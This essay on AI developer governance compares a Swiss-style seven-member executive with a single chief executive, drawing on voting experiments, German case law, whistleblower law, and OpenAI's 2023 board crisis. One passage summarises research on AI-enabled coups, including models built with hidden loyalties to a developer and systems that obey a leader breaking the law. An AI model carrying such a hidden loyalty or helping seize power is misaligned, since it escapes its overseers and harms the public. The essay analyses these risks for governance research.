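Seven heads of an AI developer would resemble these groups in that each could gain financially from a release and could doubt that one vote mattered. They would differ in most other ways. Executives talk before they decide, know one another, have jobs and reputations to lose, and need a majority to approve anything.

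Majority rule can make each person's vote much more likely to be decisive. If each participant in the mouse experiment had spared the mice 54% of the time, as people did alone, each would have had about a 1.3% chance of being decisive. Among seven executives, each equally likely to vote either way, that chance is 31%. It falls to 1.5% if each of the other six has a 90% chance of approving. The danger is therefore greatest when everyone expects a model to pass.

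Later experiments with majority voting found no increase in selfish choices. When groups of 49 voted on whether to keep money meant for measles vaccines, about 21% of participants voted to keep it, almost the same share as when people decided alone. In groups of five, participants took money from a charity in 44% of their choices, compared with 51% when they decided alone. The mouse experiment is therefore better evidence against letting any one of seven executives release a model than against a vote of all seven.

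However, a stricter voting rule may make members more willing to vote for something wrong. In *Moral Transgressions by Groups*, Feess, Kerzenmacher and Muehlheusser (2020) let groups of three vote on whether to take $1.50 meant for a charity that grants the wishes of seriously ill children. Taking the money required one, two or three votes, depending on the group. The more votes a group needed, the more of its members voted to take the money.

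The pattern persisted when the economists looked only at votes that decided the outcome, so a preference for letting others do the dirty work when one vote is enough doesn't seem to fully explain it. It weakened when random draws replaced the other two members' votes, which suggests that people feel less guilty when others have chosen the same thing. Feess and colleagues also found that members disliked going against what the others wanted.

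An AI developer that required five votes instead of four could therefore make each member less careful. But in the earlier release model, each member's chance of approving an unsafe model would have to rise from 20% to about 31% before the stricter rule lost its advantage. Requiring five votes probably still helps, but by less than it would if members stayed equally careful.

Equal power among members also has an advantage. The model in Maaser and Stratmann's *Costly Voting in Weighted Committees* predicts that unequal influence makes a bad collective choice more likely, because the more powerful members tend to support the immoral option while the weaker ones leave it to them.

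Outsiders do not spread blame evenly across a group. In an earlier experiment where members voted one after another, people gave the harshest punishment to the member whose vote decided the outcome. *Pivotal Decision Maker, Agenda Power and Collective Responsibility Attribution* (Caputo and Duch, 2024) let one member choose the proposal first, and found weaker support for the idea that people blame the decisive voter most. At an AI developer, the executive who proposed a release might attract some of the blame even if all seven had voted for it.

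A single leader can also reason that someone else would do the same thing if they refused. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the former finance chief of Enron, who said that if he had refused to go along, "they would have just found another CFO". He added that this was no excuse. The chief executive of an AI developer can convince themselves that a competitor will soon release a similar model anyway, as easily as a council of seven can.

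### The leather-spray ruling

German managers tried a version of this excuse in court. The Federal Court of Justice's *Lederspray-Urteil* (1990) concerned a company that made leather-care sprays and sold them through two subsidiaries. From late 1980, customers reported coughing, fever and trouble breathing after using the sprays. Many went to hospital with fluid in their lungs, and some were in danger of dying. The company changed its ingredients, but the reports continued.

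On 12 May 1981 the four managing directors held a special meeting. The chief chemist told them that tests had found no sign of toxicity and recommended outside tests and better warnings. All four agreed to consider a recall only if tests revealed a genuine fault or a demonstrable risk. The heads of the two subsidiaries then adopted the same policy. The trial court in Mainz counted 38 further injuries after the meeting. The company began a recall in September 1983, after federal authorities intervened.

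The trial court convicted two of the four directors and both subsidiary heads of causing bodily harm. Three received suspended prison sentences of 12 to 18 months, and the fourth a fine. The Bundesgerichtshof upheld these convictions with minor corrections, but acquitted the chemist. Its judges reasoned in five steps:

1. **Cause of the injuries.** Nobody had identified the harmful substance. The judges accepted that the sprays had caused the injuries because the trial court had ruled out every other explanation.
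2. **Duty to act.** People who put a dangerous product on the market must prevent the harm it threatens to cause. Here that meant recalling cans already in the shops. Unfinished tests, the authorities' patience and the cost of a recall did not excuse the delay.
3. **Separate departments.** The four directors respectively ran chemistry, purchasing and technology, administration, and sales. A director's duties usually follow his department, but a series of injuries concerned the whole company, so all four had to deal with it. It did not matter that one of them dominated the others.
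4. **What each director owed.** The trial court thought each could have ordered a recall alone. The federal judges disagreed, because the directors could act only together. Each therefore had to do everything possible and reasonable to persuade the group to order one, and none had tried.
5. **The likely outcome of a vote.** A director who pressed for a recall might have lost. The judges did not accept this as a defence, because every director could then escape liability by pointing to the others' inaction. For injuries after the meeting, the unanimous decision also made the directors joint perpetrators.

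The ruling shows that courts can overcome part of Hamilton's objection, since a director cannot avoid punishment just because his own vote might have changed nothing. The ruling also supports Mill's view that shared decisions need not reduce legal punishment even if they reduce public blame.

Because all four directors agreed, the judges did not have to decide what an outvoted director must do. Voting against the majority might be enough, or the director might also have to appeal to the supervisory board or warn the authorities. The sprays also injured people who used them as intended, and a court could treat a case differently if criminals had misused a model, as in many of the harms people fear from AI.

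American law is less demanding. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over a rat-infested warehouse because he had the authority to fix the problem. But that case rests on food and drug law, which does not cover AI models.

### What an outvoted executive could say

Suppose the head of safety thinks a model is dangerous, loses the vote and must then present the release to the public. The company could not safely demand that this person falsely claim to be confident in it, so journalists who asked whether the model was safe might get no answer.

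The law gives some protection to an executive who goes to the authorities. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or from using contracts to stop them. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and some people inside the company. The act protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so a head of safety would probably qualify, but a head of finance who voted the same way might not.

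European Union whistleblower rules have also covered breaches of the EU's AI Act since August 2026. They protect members of management bodies as well as ordinary employees, but an executive who simply thinks a lawful release is unwise may have nothing to report. Neither law gives an outvoted executive a general right to criticise colleagues in the press.

A company can also restrict speech through money. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after a public outcry. A collegiality rule backed by the threat of lost shares would similarly restrict what seven executives could say.

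The California act requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so the seven could not lawfully vote to keep such an incident secret. But a disagreement about a release is not itself an incident, so the state might never learn that three of the seven voted against the release.

Investors have no general right to hear about every internal disagreement. But the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a share offering can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about its basis. A company that declared a model safe while its head of safety and two other leaders disagreed would be taking a legal risk, though a junior engineer's doubts would matter much less.

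If a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about its policies or operations, the company must disclose the circumstances, normally within four business days. When a top executive leaves, the company must usually announce the departure but not the reason. An outvoted executive who was not also a director could therefore resign without investors learning why.

#### The use of a published dissent

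Courts show that institutions can survive open disagreement. US Supreme Court judges publish dissents, and Germany's constitutional court has allowed them since the early 1970s. Even in Switzerland, where ministers deliberate in secret, judges on the highest court normally deliberate in public when they cannot agree. A dissent also preserves an argument that later judges may adopt. John Marshall Harlan was the only judge to dissent when the US Supreme Court upheld racial segregation in 1896, and the court unanimously rejected segregation in public schools 58 years later.

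Dissents at central banks also convey information. The Bank of England publishes individual votes on interest rates, and economists have found that the votes help predict its later decisions. But too much openness can discourage dissent. After members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee learned in 1993 that the public would eventually read transcripts of their meetings, they voiced disagreement less often.

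An AI developer has additional reasons to be cautious about publishing a dissent, because attackers might learn from it which weakness to exploit and lawyers would quote it after an accident. These risks justify delaying or editing a dissent, but not preventing anyone from recording it. Recording a dissent already protects directors in one situation under Delaware law. They are personally liable for an unlawful dividend, but one who voted against it can avoid liability by having the dissent entered in the minutes.

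### Four votes to three

Suppose seven heads vote four to three to release a model. The head of safety, who voted against, has warned in writing that the model could help criminals break into hospital networks. All seven then defend the release. Five months later, attackers use the model to shut down a group of hospitals, and patients die.

If the seven members approve a release by four votes to three, any one of the four could have stopped it by switching sides. In a unanimous vote, no single member could have done so. A close vote therefore makes individual responsibility unusually clear, as long as someone outside the seven can see how each member voted.

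The table compares this case with one in which a chief executive heard from six advisers and approved the release. In both cases, the company is American and its board can dismiss its leaders.

| | Seven joint heads | One chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Public blame | Spread over all seven, including the three who objected | Mostly on the chief executive |
| Dismissal | The board can remove the four, all seven or nobody | The board can remove one person |
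| Claims by victims | Mainly against the company, possibly also against the four | Mainly against the company, possibly also against the chief executive |
| Claims by shareholders | Strongest against anyone who knowingly ignored the warning | The same |
| Position of those who objected | Their votes help them, but their public statements may not | Their written advice can show that they objected |

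The board would face a harder choice under joint leadership. If four of the seven leaders had backed the mistake, removing only those four would leave the company with three leaders in the middle of a crisis. Removing all seven would follow the logic of collective responsibility but punish the three who had been right. A board that dislikes both options may remove nobody. If the leaders had Swiss-style job security, the board couldn't remove any of them until their terms ended.

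Personal lawsuits would probably achieve less than dismissal under either structure. American executives can be personally liable for wrongful acts they took part in, but victims normally sue the company because it has more money. Shareholders suing over failed oversight must show bad faith, which is difficult, and companies usually insure their leaders. The head of safety's written warning could matter a great deal in a lawsuit, since it would show that the four knew about the danger.

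The chief executive's responsibility is clearer, though not perfectly so. Hamilton warned that a council could become a "cloak" for a leader's faults, and a chief executive might say that most advisers supported the release. A written record of each adviser's opinion, as Mill proposed, would let the board check that claim.

Knowing whom to blame also helps little if nobody can dismiss that person. After a harmful release at Meta, everyone would blame Mark Zuckerberg, but he controls the shareholder vote. Seven heads under an independent board could be more accountable than he is, even if the board needed time to work out what had happened.

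Once the first reports of attacks arrived, the seven would also have to decide whether to withdraw the model. If a court applied the leather-spray reasoning, the three who had opposed the release would have to press for withdrawal as hard as the others. They might be the first to see the need. But under the Swiss rule they would have spent five months defending the release, and would now have to explain publicly why they had changed their minds.

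## Would seven heads keep one person from controlling advanced AI?

Seven heads would make it harder for one person to take control of advanced AI, but only if that person had not chosen the other six. OpenAI's board was able to dismiss its chief executive in November 2023 only because several directors had recently left, and he was back four days later.

### Why a leader might need fewer people

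People who seize power have always needed many others to go along. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep working, and an attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could weaken this protection, because AI systems could do much of the work for which leaders now depend on people. They are concerned about heads of state and generals as well as the leaders of AI developers, and they describe three dangers:

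- AI systems inside a government, army or company may obey the person at the top even when that person breaks the law.
- Someone who helps build a system may give it a secret loyalty, which it keeps after other organisations start using it.
- A few people may have sole access to AI that is far more capable than anyone else's.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to publish rules that forbid their models from helping anyone seize power, and to apply those rules to models used inside the company too. They want outside auditors to check models for hidden loyalties. They also say developers should tell others how capable their unreleased systems are, and should prevent anyone senior from using those systems without safeguards. They want governments to give both their legislatures and their executive branches enough expertise to oversee the developers, and to avoid merging AI development into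 a single project unless other risks make that necessary.

A collective executive would help most with the danger of one person having sole access to the strongest model, since no head could decide alone who may use it and for what. It would help less with secret loyalties, because if the head of research built one into a model, the other six might miss it as easily as a chief executive would. Under either structure, the company would need reliable records of who had changed or instructed its systems, and someone outside the chain of command to check those records.

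In late November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to do so and thought that in many cases it should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta both supported keeping humans in charge. Dario Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. The dispute was about whether humans or AI should make decisions, but a company could keep humans in charge and still leave every important decision to one person. OpenAI's founders had fallen out over that possibility nine years earlier.

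### The founders' emails of 2017

OpenAI's founders intended from the start to have a group decide on dangerous technology. In November 2015 Altman emailed Elon Musk to propose a five-member board, whose consent the bylaws would require before OpenAI released anything that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published the email during its legal fight with Musk. OpenAI chose which emails to release, so they may favour its side.

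By the summer of 2017, Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company to pay for computing power, but they disagreed about who would control it. In September Musk proposed a board of 12 directors, or probably 16 "if this board really ends up deciding the fate of the world". He would appoint four, and the ordinary shareholders would elect Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would clearly control the company at first but that this would "change quickly". On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, the smallest share he was comfortable with.

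However, Musk's rule for admitting directors could have kept him in control. Each new director would have needed the consent of all but one of the existing directors. Once he had filled his four seats on a board of seven, his appointees would have had a majority, and any two of them could have blocked every newcomer and kept the board from growing to 16.

On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman emailed Musk to object that his structure offered him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work. They wrote that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that once a company was on track to build AGI, the company would matter much more than any individual. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked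 why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI related to his political goals.

Musk answered nine minutes later that discussions were over, and he left OpenAI's board the following February. In court in May 2026, Altman recalled that when the founders once asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman also testified that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

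Sutskever and Brockman admitted in the same email that they had kept their concerns to themselves for fear of damaging the relationship. They thought only Altman had really counterbalanced Musk. Four founders negotiating as partners had therefore come close to giving one of them control, partly because two of the others did not want to upset him.

### Four days in November 2023

By 2023 Altman was OpenAI's chief executive, and a nonprofit's board governed its for-profit business. The board did not answer to shareholders, and its independent directors held no shares in the business. The board's six members were Altman; Brockman, the chair; Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

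On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he then quit the company. OpenAI (2023) said Altman was dismissed because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

The four had prepared the dismissal in secret. Sutskever had written the outsiders a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. In sworn testimony from October 2025, parts of which appear in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he said he sent the memo as a disappearing email and left Altman out because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no advance notice. Its chief executive,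 Satya Nadella, later said in court that the episode looked like "amateur city" to him, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that letting that happen would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but did not think OpenAI faced them.

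On Sunday night the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, instead of bringing Altman back. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone at OpenAI who wanted to join them. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the remaining directors resigned and reversed the decision, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Investors were exploring legal action. Many employees stood to lose money because they had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion.

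Sutskever apologised publicly and signed the letter himself. He later testified that he had changed sides to save the company. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by the technology executive Bret Taylor and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers. Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer. Nadella called the changes a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance" in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023).

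### What the review and the trial added

The new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had described its reasons accurately, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected to destabilise the company. According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation, the review produced no written report, so outsiders have only OpenAI's summary.

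More evidence emerged in the spring of 2026, when Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that no single incident had led to Altman's dismissal, and that the directors were concerned about his honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Murati complained that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied trying to deceive the board and said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's duties as a charity, so the verdict did not settle whether the board had been right about Altman.

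Sutskever's testimony weakened the board's case in one respect, because it showed that the directors' four votes relied heavily on the account of one executive, Murati. Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo had come from her, and he had not spoken to the other people involved. In the memo, he accused Altman of misreporting a colleague's opinion about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, but he had not asked that colleague about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He also thought the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

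Trust and safety overlap more than WilmerHale's distinction suggests, because directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them about a safety review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk, said that a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a review and lied about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. He was speaking hypothetically, since Musk's lawyers still had to prove that this had happened.

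The trial also showed that Altman helped choose the people who would supervise him, just after the board had dismissed him. He and Microsoft executives discussed possible directors in text messages. Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, according to GeekWire. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

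### What the board did not control

OpenAI's directors had all the formal power they needed to dismiss Sam Altman, but they did not control the staff, the money or most of the computing power. Employees could leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman wrote on his return that the leadership team was clearly ready to run the company without him. If so, the board had enough capable managers but could not get them to accept his dismissal.

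In some ways, seven executives would be in a stronger position than those directors. The board depended on Altman for much of its information, and Sutskever saw McCauley, a director, at OpenAI's offices only about as often as the board met. Seven heads would each run part of the company, hear about problems directly and have their own standing with staff, suppliers and investors. It would be harder for any one of them to get 97% of the employees to follow. But this works only if those relationships are divided among the seven. If one of them hired most of the researchers and dealt with all the large investors, the other six might have to give in even after outvoting that person.

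OpenAI could not function without its employees, so their threat to leave in 2023 was stronger than a vote of the board. Musk had told his co-founders in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power, and this was true of the staff in 2023. If AI systems did most of the work, a mass resignation would matter much less. A board could then dismiss a popular leader more easily, but a leader could also ignore the staff more easily. The outcome of a dispute would depend more on who could instruct the systems, which the company would have to settle before the dispute began.

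### It matters who chooses the seven

Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year before it happened. He testified that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Three directors left during 2023, for different reasons, and that gave him the majority he needed. The board became able to act against the chief executive because its members changed, while its rules and powers stayed the same. Its membership changed again after Altman returned.

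The protection offered by seven heads would depend heavily on their willingness to refuse. As an illustration, suppose one of them wants to use the company's best model to gain power and needs the votes of three others. If each of the other six has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the rest, the chance of getting at least three votes is 1.6%. It rises to 26% if each has a 30% chance of agreeing, and to 66% if each has a 50% chance.

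Seven friends may notice early that one of them is changing, because they talk often and know one another well, but they may also give that person the benefit of the doubt for too long, as Sutskever and Brockman nearly did with Musk. Seven appointees of one founder are less able to object if the founder can replace them. People chosen by rival groups have a reason to watch one another and can expect outside support when they object. But they may also obstruct good decisions to help their own side, or divide the advantages among themselves, as Uruguay's two big parties did with public jobs.

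In Switzerland, the largest party has fewer than a third of the seats in parliament, so every minister owes the job partly to rival parties. In 2007 the Swiss People's Party wanted its dominant figure, Christoph Blocher, to remain in the government. The other parties instead elected Eveline Widmer-Schlumpf, a member of his party whom it had not nominated. The party's leaders demanded that she resign and later expelled her cantonal branch, but they could not remove her from office, and she served for eight years. Equal votes in the Federal Council help keep one person from taking control because no party leader or fellow minister decides who casts them.

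Anthropic's seven founders, by contrast, chose themselves as the holders of their joint vote. They are friends and their seats are secure, which is better than if one founder had appointed the rest. They also showed they were willing to break with a leader when they left Altman's company. But if the two Amodeis agreed, they would need only two more votes, and all seven founders became rich from the same shares.

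The Founder LLC therefore protects Anthropic better against one founder than against the founders as a group. The main internal check on the group is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, through the directors it elects. Although the LLC has seven equal members like the Federal Council, Anthropic's board is more like the Council in how its members are chosen, because two separate groups select them.

### When the group itself is the danger

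Alexander Hamilton thought that dividing the executive would make abuse more likely. He endorsed the maxim that executive power is "more easily confined when it is ONE", because the public then has a single person to watch. He also thought several leaders acting together were more dangerous than any one of them, because they could combine their influence, perhaps at the urging of "an artful leader".

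In 1795 France gave executive power to a Directory of five equal members to prevent another dictatorship. In September 1797 three of the directors used the army to remove the other two. Two years later one director, Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, helped Napoleon Bonaparte overthrow the government.

A leader can also emerge without a coup. In mid-1924 the Politburo, the top committee of the Soviet Communist Party, had seven full members. One was Joseph Stalin, who had great influence over party appointments as general secretary. By the end of 1930 he was the only one of the seven still on the committee. Both cases come from governments that had recently emerged from revolution and civil war, so they are weak evidence of how likely this is in a company, but they do show what to look for. At an AI developer, the head who controls senior hiring, or access to the strongest models, could become more powerful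 than the other six while all seven still had one vote each.

OpenAI's board also came close to putting two of the leading AI developers under one leadership. On the weekend after the dismissal, its four remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership of OpenAI. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea, but he recalled that none of the other three opposed it. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Had they succeeded, four people would have made this change within days, without consulting the staff of either company.

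Seven leaders also give spies and criminals more people to bribe, blackmail or deceive. Suppose an attacker has an independent 2% chance of compromising each leader in a year. With seven leaders instead of one, the chance of compromising at least one rises from 2% to 13%, but the chance of compromising a majority is only about one in 190,000. So a collective executive is worse at keeping secrets from an attacker but much better at keeping the attacker from taking control, as long as no member can release, copy or redirect a model alone. If the other six are evenly divided on a question, though, one compromised member can decide the outcome.

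Hamilton's point about visibility also applies to some extent to AI developers. A government, court or journalist who wants to know what OpenAI is doing can start with Altman, while seven people who keep their votes secret are harder to question. But a single head is easier to restrain only if somebody else has the power to do it and can withstand the backlash. Altman's directors had watched him for years and still could not restrain him.

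### Can any structure resist the profit motive?

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita argued more generally from OpenAI's crisis that even creative corporate structures will struggle to tame the profit motive. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales had earlier described a related process they called "amoral drift". For example, a buyer who cares only about profit can take over a well-behaved company even if most shareholders would rather it stayed well-behaved, because each knows that their few shares will not decide the outcome.

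OpenAI's history fits this argument quite well. The three outsiders on its board held no shares and answered to no investor, yet they could not hold out against people with money at stake. Financial pressure had also affected the founders in 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman that they had not pressed the question of control because they expected to do well financially within two or three years. Seven heads paid in shares would all feel that pressure at once, so dividing power among them would not remove it.

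OpenAI's board may have failed because it acted badly, and a better-prepared board might have succeeded. The directors had not questioned the people named in the memo, warned Microsoft or found a permanent successor, and they gave the staff almost no explanation. But some of these mistakes were hard to avoid. The directors could hardly have consulted widely without Altman finding out, and Sutskever was convinced that Altman would then have stopped them.

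In 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and postponed training its next model, though both decisions risked costing it money. A developer evidently does not always put profit first. But Anthropic had a single chief executive at the time, and nobody outside the company knows whether its trust or its founders' joint control made any difference. If the decisions came from the convictions of its present leaders, they are weak evidence of how the company would act under different leaders with the same structure.

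Tallarita recommended using corporate governance to bring profit and safety closer together. Governments can help, for instance by making developers pay for the harm their models cause, and such rules would work whether a developer had one head or seven.

The most direct way to resist investors is to give them fewer votes, as Anthropic has done. That protects a developer's leaders from shareholders who want a faster release, but it equally protects leaders who misuse the technology. Switzerland avoids this problem because its ministers depend on a parliament that voters can replace. A company that wants protection from both its investors and its founders would need some other group to choose its leaders. OpenAI's three outside directors had no financial stake, but they also had no constituency to support them when the staff, the investors and Microsoft turned against them.

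## What would a Swiss-style body inside an AI developer look like?

A Swiss-style body could run an AI developer, sit as its board of directors or hold a veto over a few safety decisions. Most of the Swiss rules about meetings and paperwork would work in any of these roles. The rules that make ministers independent are much harder to copy, so the difficult part of any design is deciding who chooses the members and who can remove them.

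Nobody appears to have proposed the Swiss model for an AI developer. The closest published plans would give employees a chamber in the company's government, set up an ethics board, or place a supervisor inside the company with the power to stop its work. A workable design could borrow from all three, and its exact numbers, such as term length, would be open to argument.

### Which Swiss rules could a company use?

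| Swiss rule | Transferable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seven members have equal rank | Yes | Company law allows it, and five or nine members would work too |
| Parliament elects them for four years | With changes | A company has no parliament, so its board or several groups must choose |
| Nobody can dismiss them mid-term | No | A board can normally remove executives, and needs to if one breaks the law |
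| Rival parties share the seats | With changes | Groups with different interests could choose members instead |
| Each member heads a ministry | With changes | Releases and restarts must stay outside any one member's field |
| The presidency rotates every year | Yes | The chair has few powers, so a handover costs little |
| Every member sees proposals and can object in writing | Yes | This works even under a single chief executive |
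| Members tell one another about risks in their fields | With changes | They should do it in writing, since oral briefings failed at Credit Suisse |
| A central staff office runs the paperwork | Yes | The company can hire one that reports to no single member |
| At least four members must take part | Yes | They can join by phone |
| A simple majority decides | With changes | A release should need five votes |
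| The chair's vote counts twice in a tie | With changes | A tied vote on a release should fail |
| Members with a personal interest step aside | With changes | Executives who own shares all have an interest in a release |
| Any member can ask for a meeting | Yes | One worried member can then get a hearing |
| Committees prepare decisions but do not make them | Yes | This keeps three members from taking over |
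| Each member has a deputy among the other six | Yes | The deputy only has to keep up with the files |
| The president can act alone in an emergency | With changes | One person should be able to stop something, but not to release it |
| Members defend decisions they opposed | With changes | They can explain a decision but should not claim confidence they lack |
| Minutes stay secret for 30 years | No | Directors can inspect company records, and courts can demand them |
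| The whole body answers for its decisions | With changes | Courts also judge individuals, so the company must record each vote |
| Parliament and voters can correct decisions | No | A company has no voters, and nobody can fully take back a copied model |

Of these 21 rules, eight would work as they stand, ten would need changes and three would not transfer. Two of those three, job security and secrecy, protect Swiss ministers from pressure. A company that copied only the other rules could hold orderly meetings, but its seven members might still lose their jobs because of how they voted.

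The Swiss rule on personal interests would cause trouble in an AI company. Under the Swiss Federal Assembly's act on government organisation, ministers must step aside if they have "an immediate personal interest" in a matter. If the seven members were executives who owned shares, a literal reading could exclude all of them from every vote on a release. The company could limit the rule to interests that only some members have, such as a stake in a supplier. It could also pay members in cash rather than shares, which is realistic for an oversight body but would make it hard to recruit top executives.

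The Swiss emergency rules set no deadline for approving what the president has done alone. But the same act requires the full council to inform the responsible body in parliament within 24 hours of issuing certain orders to protect the country's security or interests. An AI developer could adopt a similar deadline, requiring anyone who halts a project alone to tell the board within a day.

### Three designs side by side

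The table gives one version of each design. In all three, one person acting alone can stop an activity but cannot release a model or restart a halted job.

| | Seven executives | Board with a short list | Oversight body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The board, with five of seven directors in favour | Shareholders or a trust, as now | The board, the staff and a scientific academy choose two each, and those six choose the seventh |
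| Term | Four years | Three years, with staggered elections | Six years, without renewal |
| Who can remove them | Five of seven directors, for serious cause | Whoever elected them | Five of the other six members, for misconduct |
| What they decide | Everything a chief executive decides now | Very large training runs, risky releases, restarts after serious incidents, and terms with governments | Whether to block a very large training run, a risky release, or AI agents working outside a test environment |
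| Quorum | Four, or five for a release | Four, or five for a release | Three |
| Votes needed | A majority, or five for a release | A majority, or five for a release | Three to block |
| Chair | One of the seven, for a year | An outside director, for a year | One of the seven, for a year |
| Acting alone in an emergency | The member on duty can halt research | The chief executive can halt anything | The member on duty can suspend a listed activity for 72 hours |
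| What goes on record | Each member's written verdict and vote, open to the board | Each director's vote and the chief executive's proposal | Each vote, including decisions not to block |
| What the public learns | The decision and reasons at once, the votes after two years | The decision and reasons at once, the votes after two years | Every block or override with its reasons, minus dangerous details |

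### Seven executives and no chief

The seven could divide the company into research, computing, safety, security, products, finance and government relations. Each would run one field day to day, but all seven would decide on releases, very large training runs and restarts.

They would need a written file on each of these decisions. The files could follow the proposal in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026). The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error. Its long-term aim is a "safety case", a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

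Choosing the seven executives is harder. If appointments at a company with Anthropic's board needed five votes, neither the trust's four directors nor the other three could fill a post alone. Requiring five votes for dismissals too would protect an executive from four directors who disliked how the executive voted on an issue, though a court might not enforce a strict limit on removal. But either group could block every candidate, so departing executives would have to stay until the board agreed on a successor. The executives would also have to stay off the board so that they didn't vote on their own jobs. At Anthropic, Dario and Daniela Amodei could not be both executives and directors.

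In *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025), Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain, proposed a bolder change, adding a second chamber to represent workers alongside the investors' board. Each chamber could veto the company's main strategic decisions, and the two would elect its top management together. She argues that regulators always know less about AI than the people building it, and learn it later. She thinks protecting whistleblowers is not enough because it gives workers no power over the company's decisions.

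Of all the proposals, Ferreras's plan comes closest to the Swiss parliament, whose two chambers elect the government together. She does not ask for equal executives, and two chambers could also elect one chief executive. Still, under her plan seven heads would have two constituencies with partly different interests, which OpenAI's outside directors lacked in 2023.

The events of that November are also the best argument against a workers' chamber. One at OpenAI would very probably have voted to keep Sam Altman, because almost all the staff wanted him to stay. Employees who own a lot of stock do little to check investors' influence, so a chamber might work better if its members were paid only in cash.

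### A board that keeps a short list for itself

Company boards can already decide on releases, but few do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of 12 developers' safety rules, found board-level oversight of risk at only three. At Naver, a South Korean internet company, the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. In most cases, though, the chief executive keeps wide discretion over whether to go ahead.

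Board involvement has grown since then, at least on paper. In September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company promised to set up a board committee to evaluate reports from internal and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. A committee that evaluates audits also has less power than one that decides whether to release a model.

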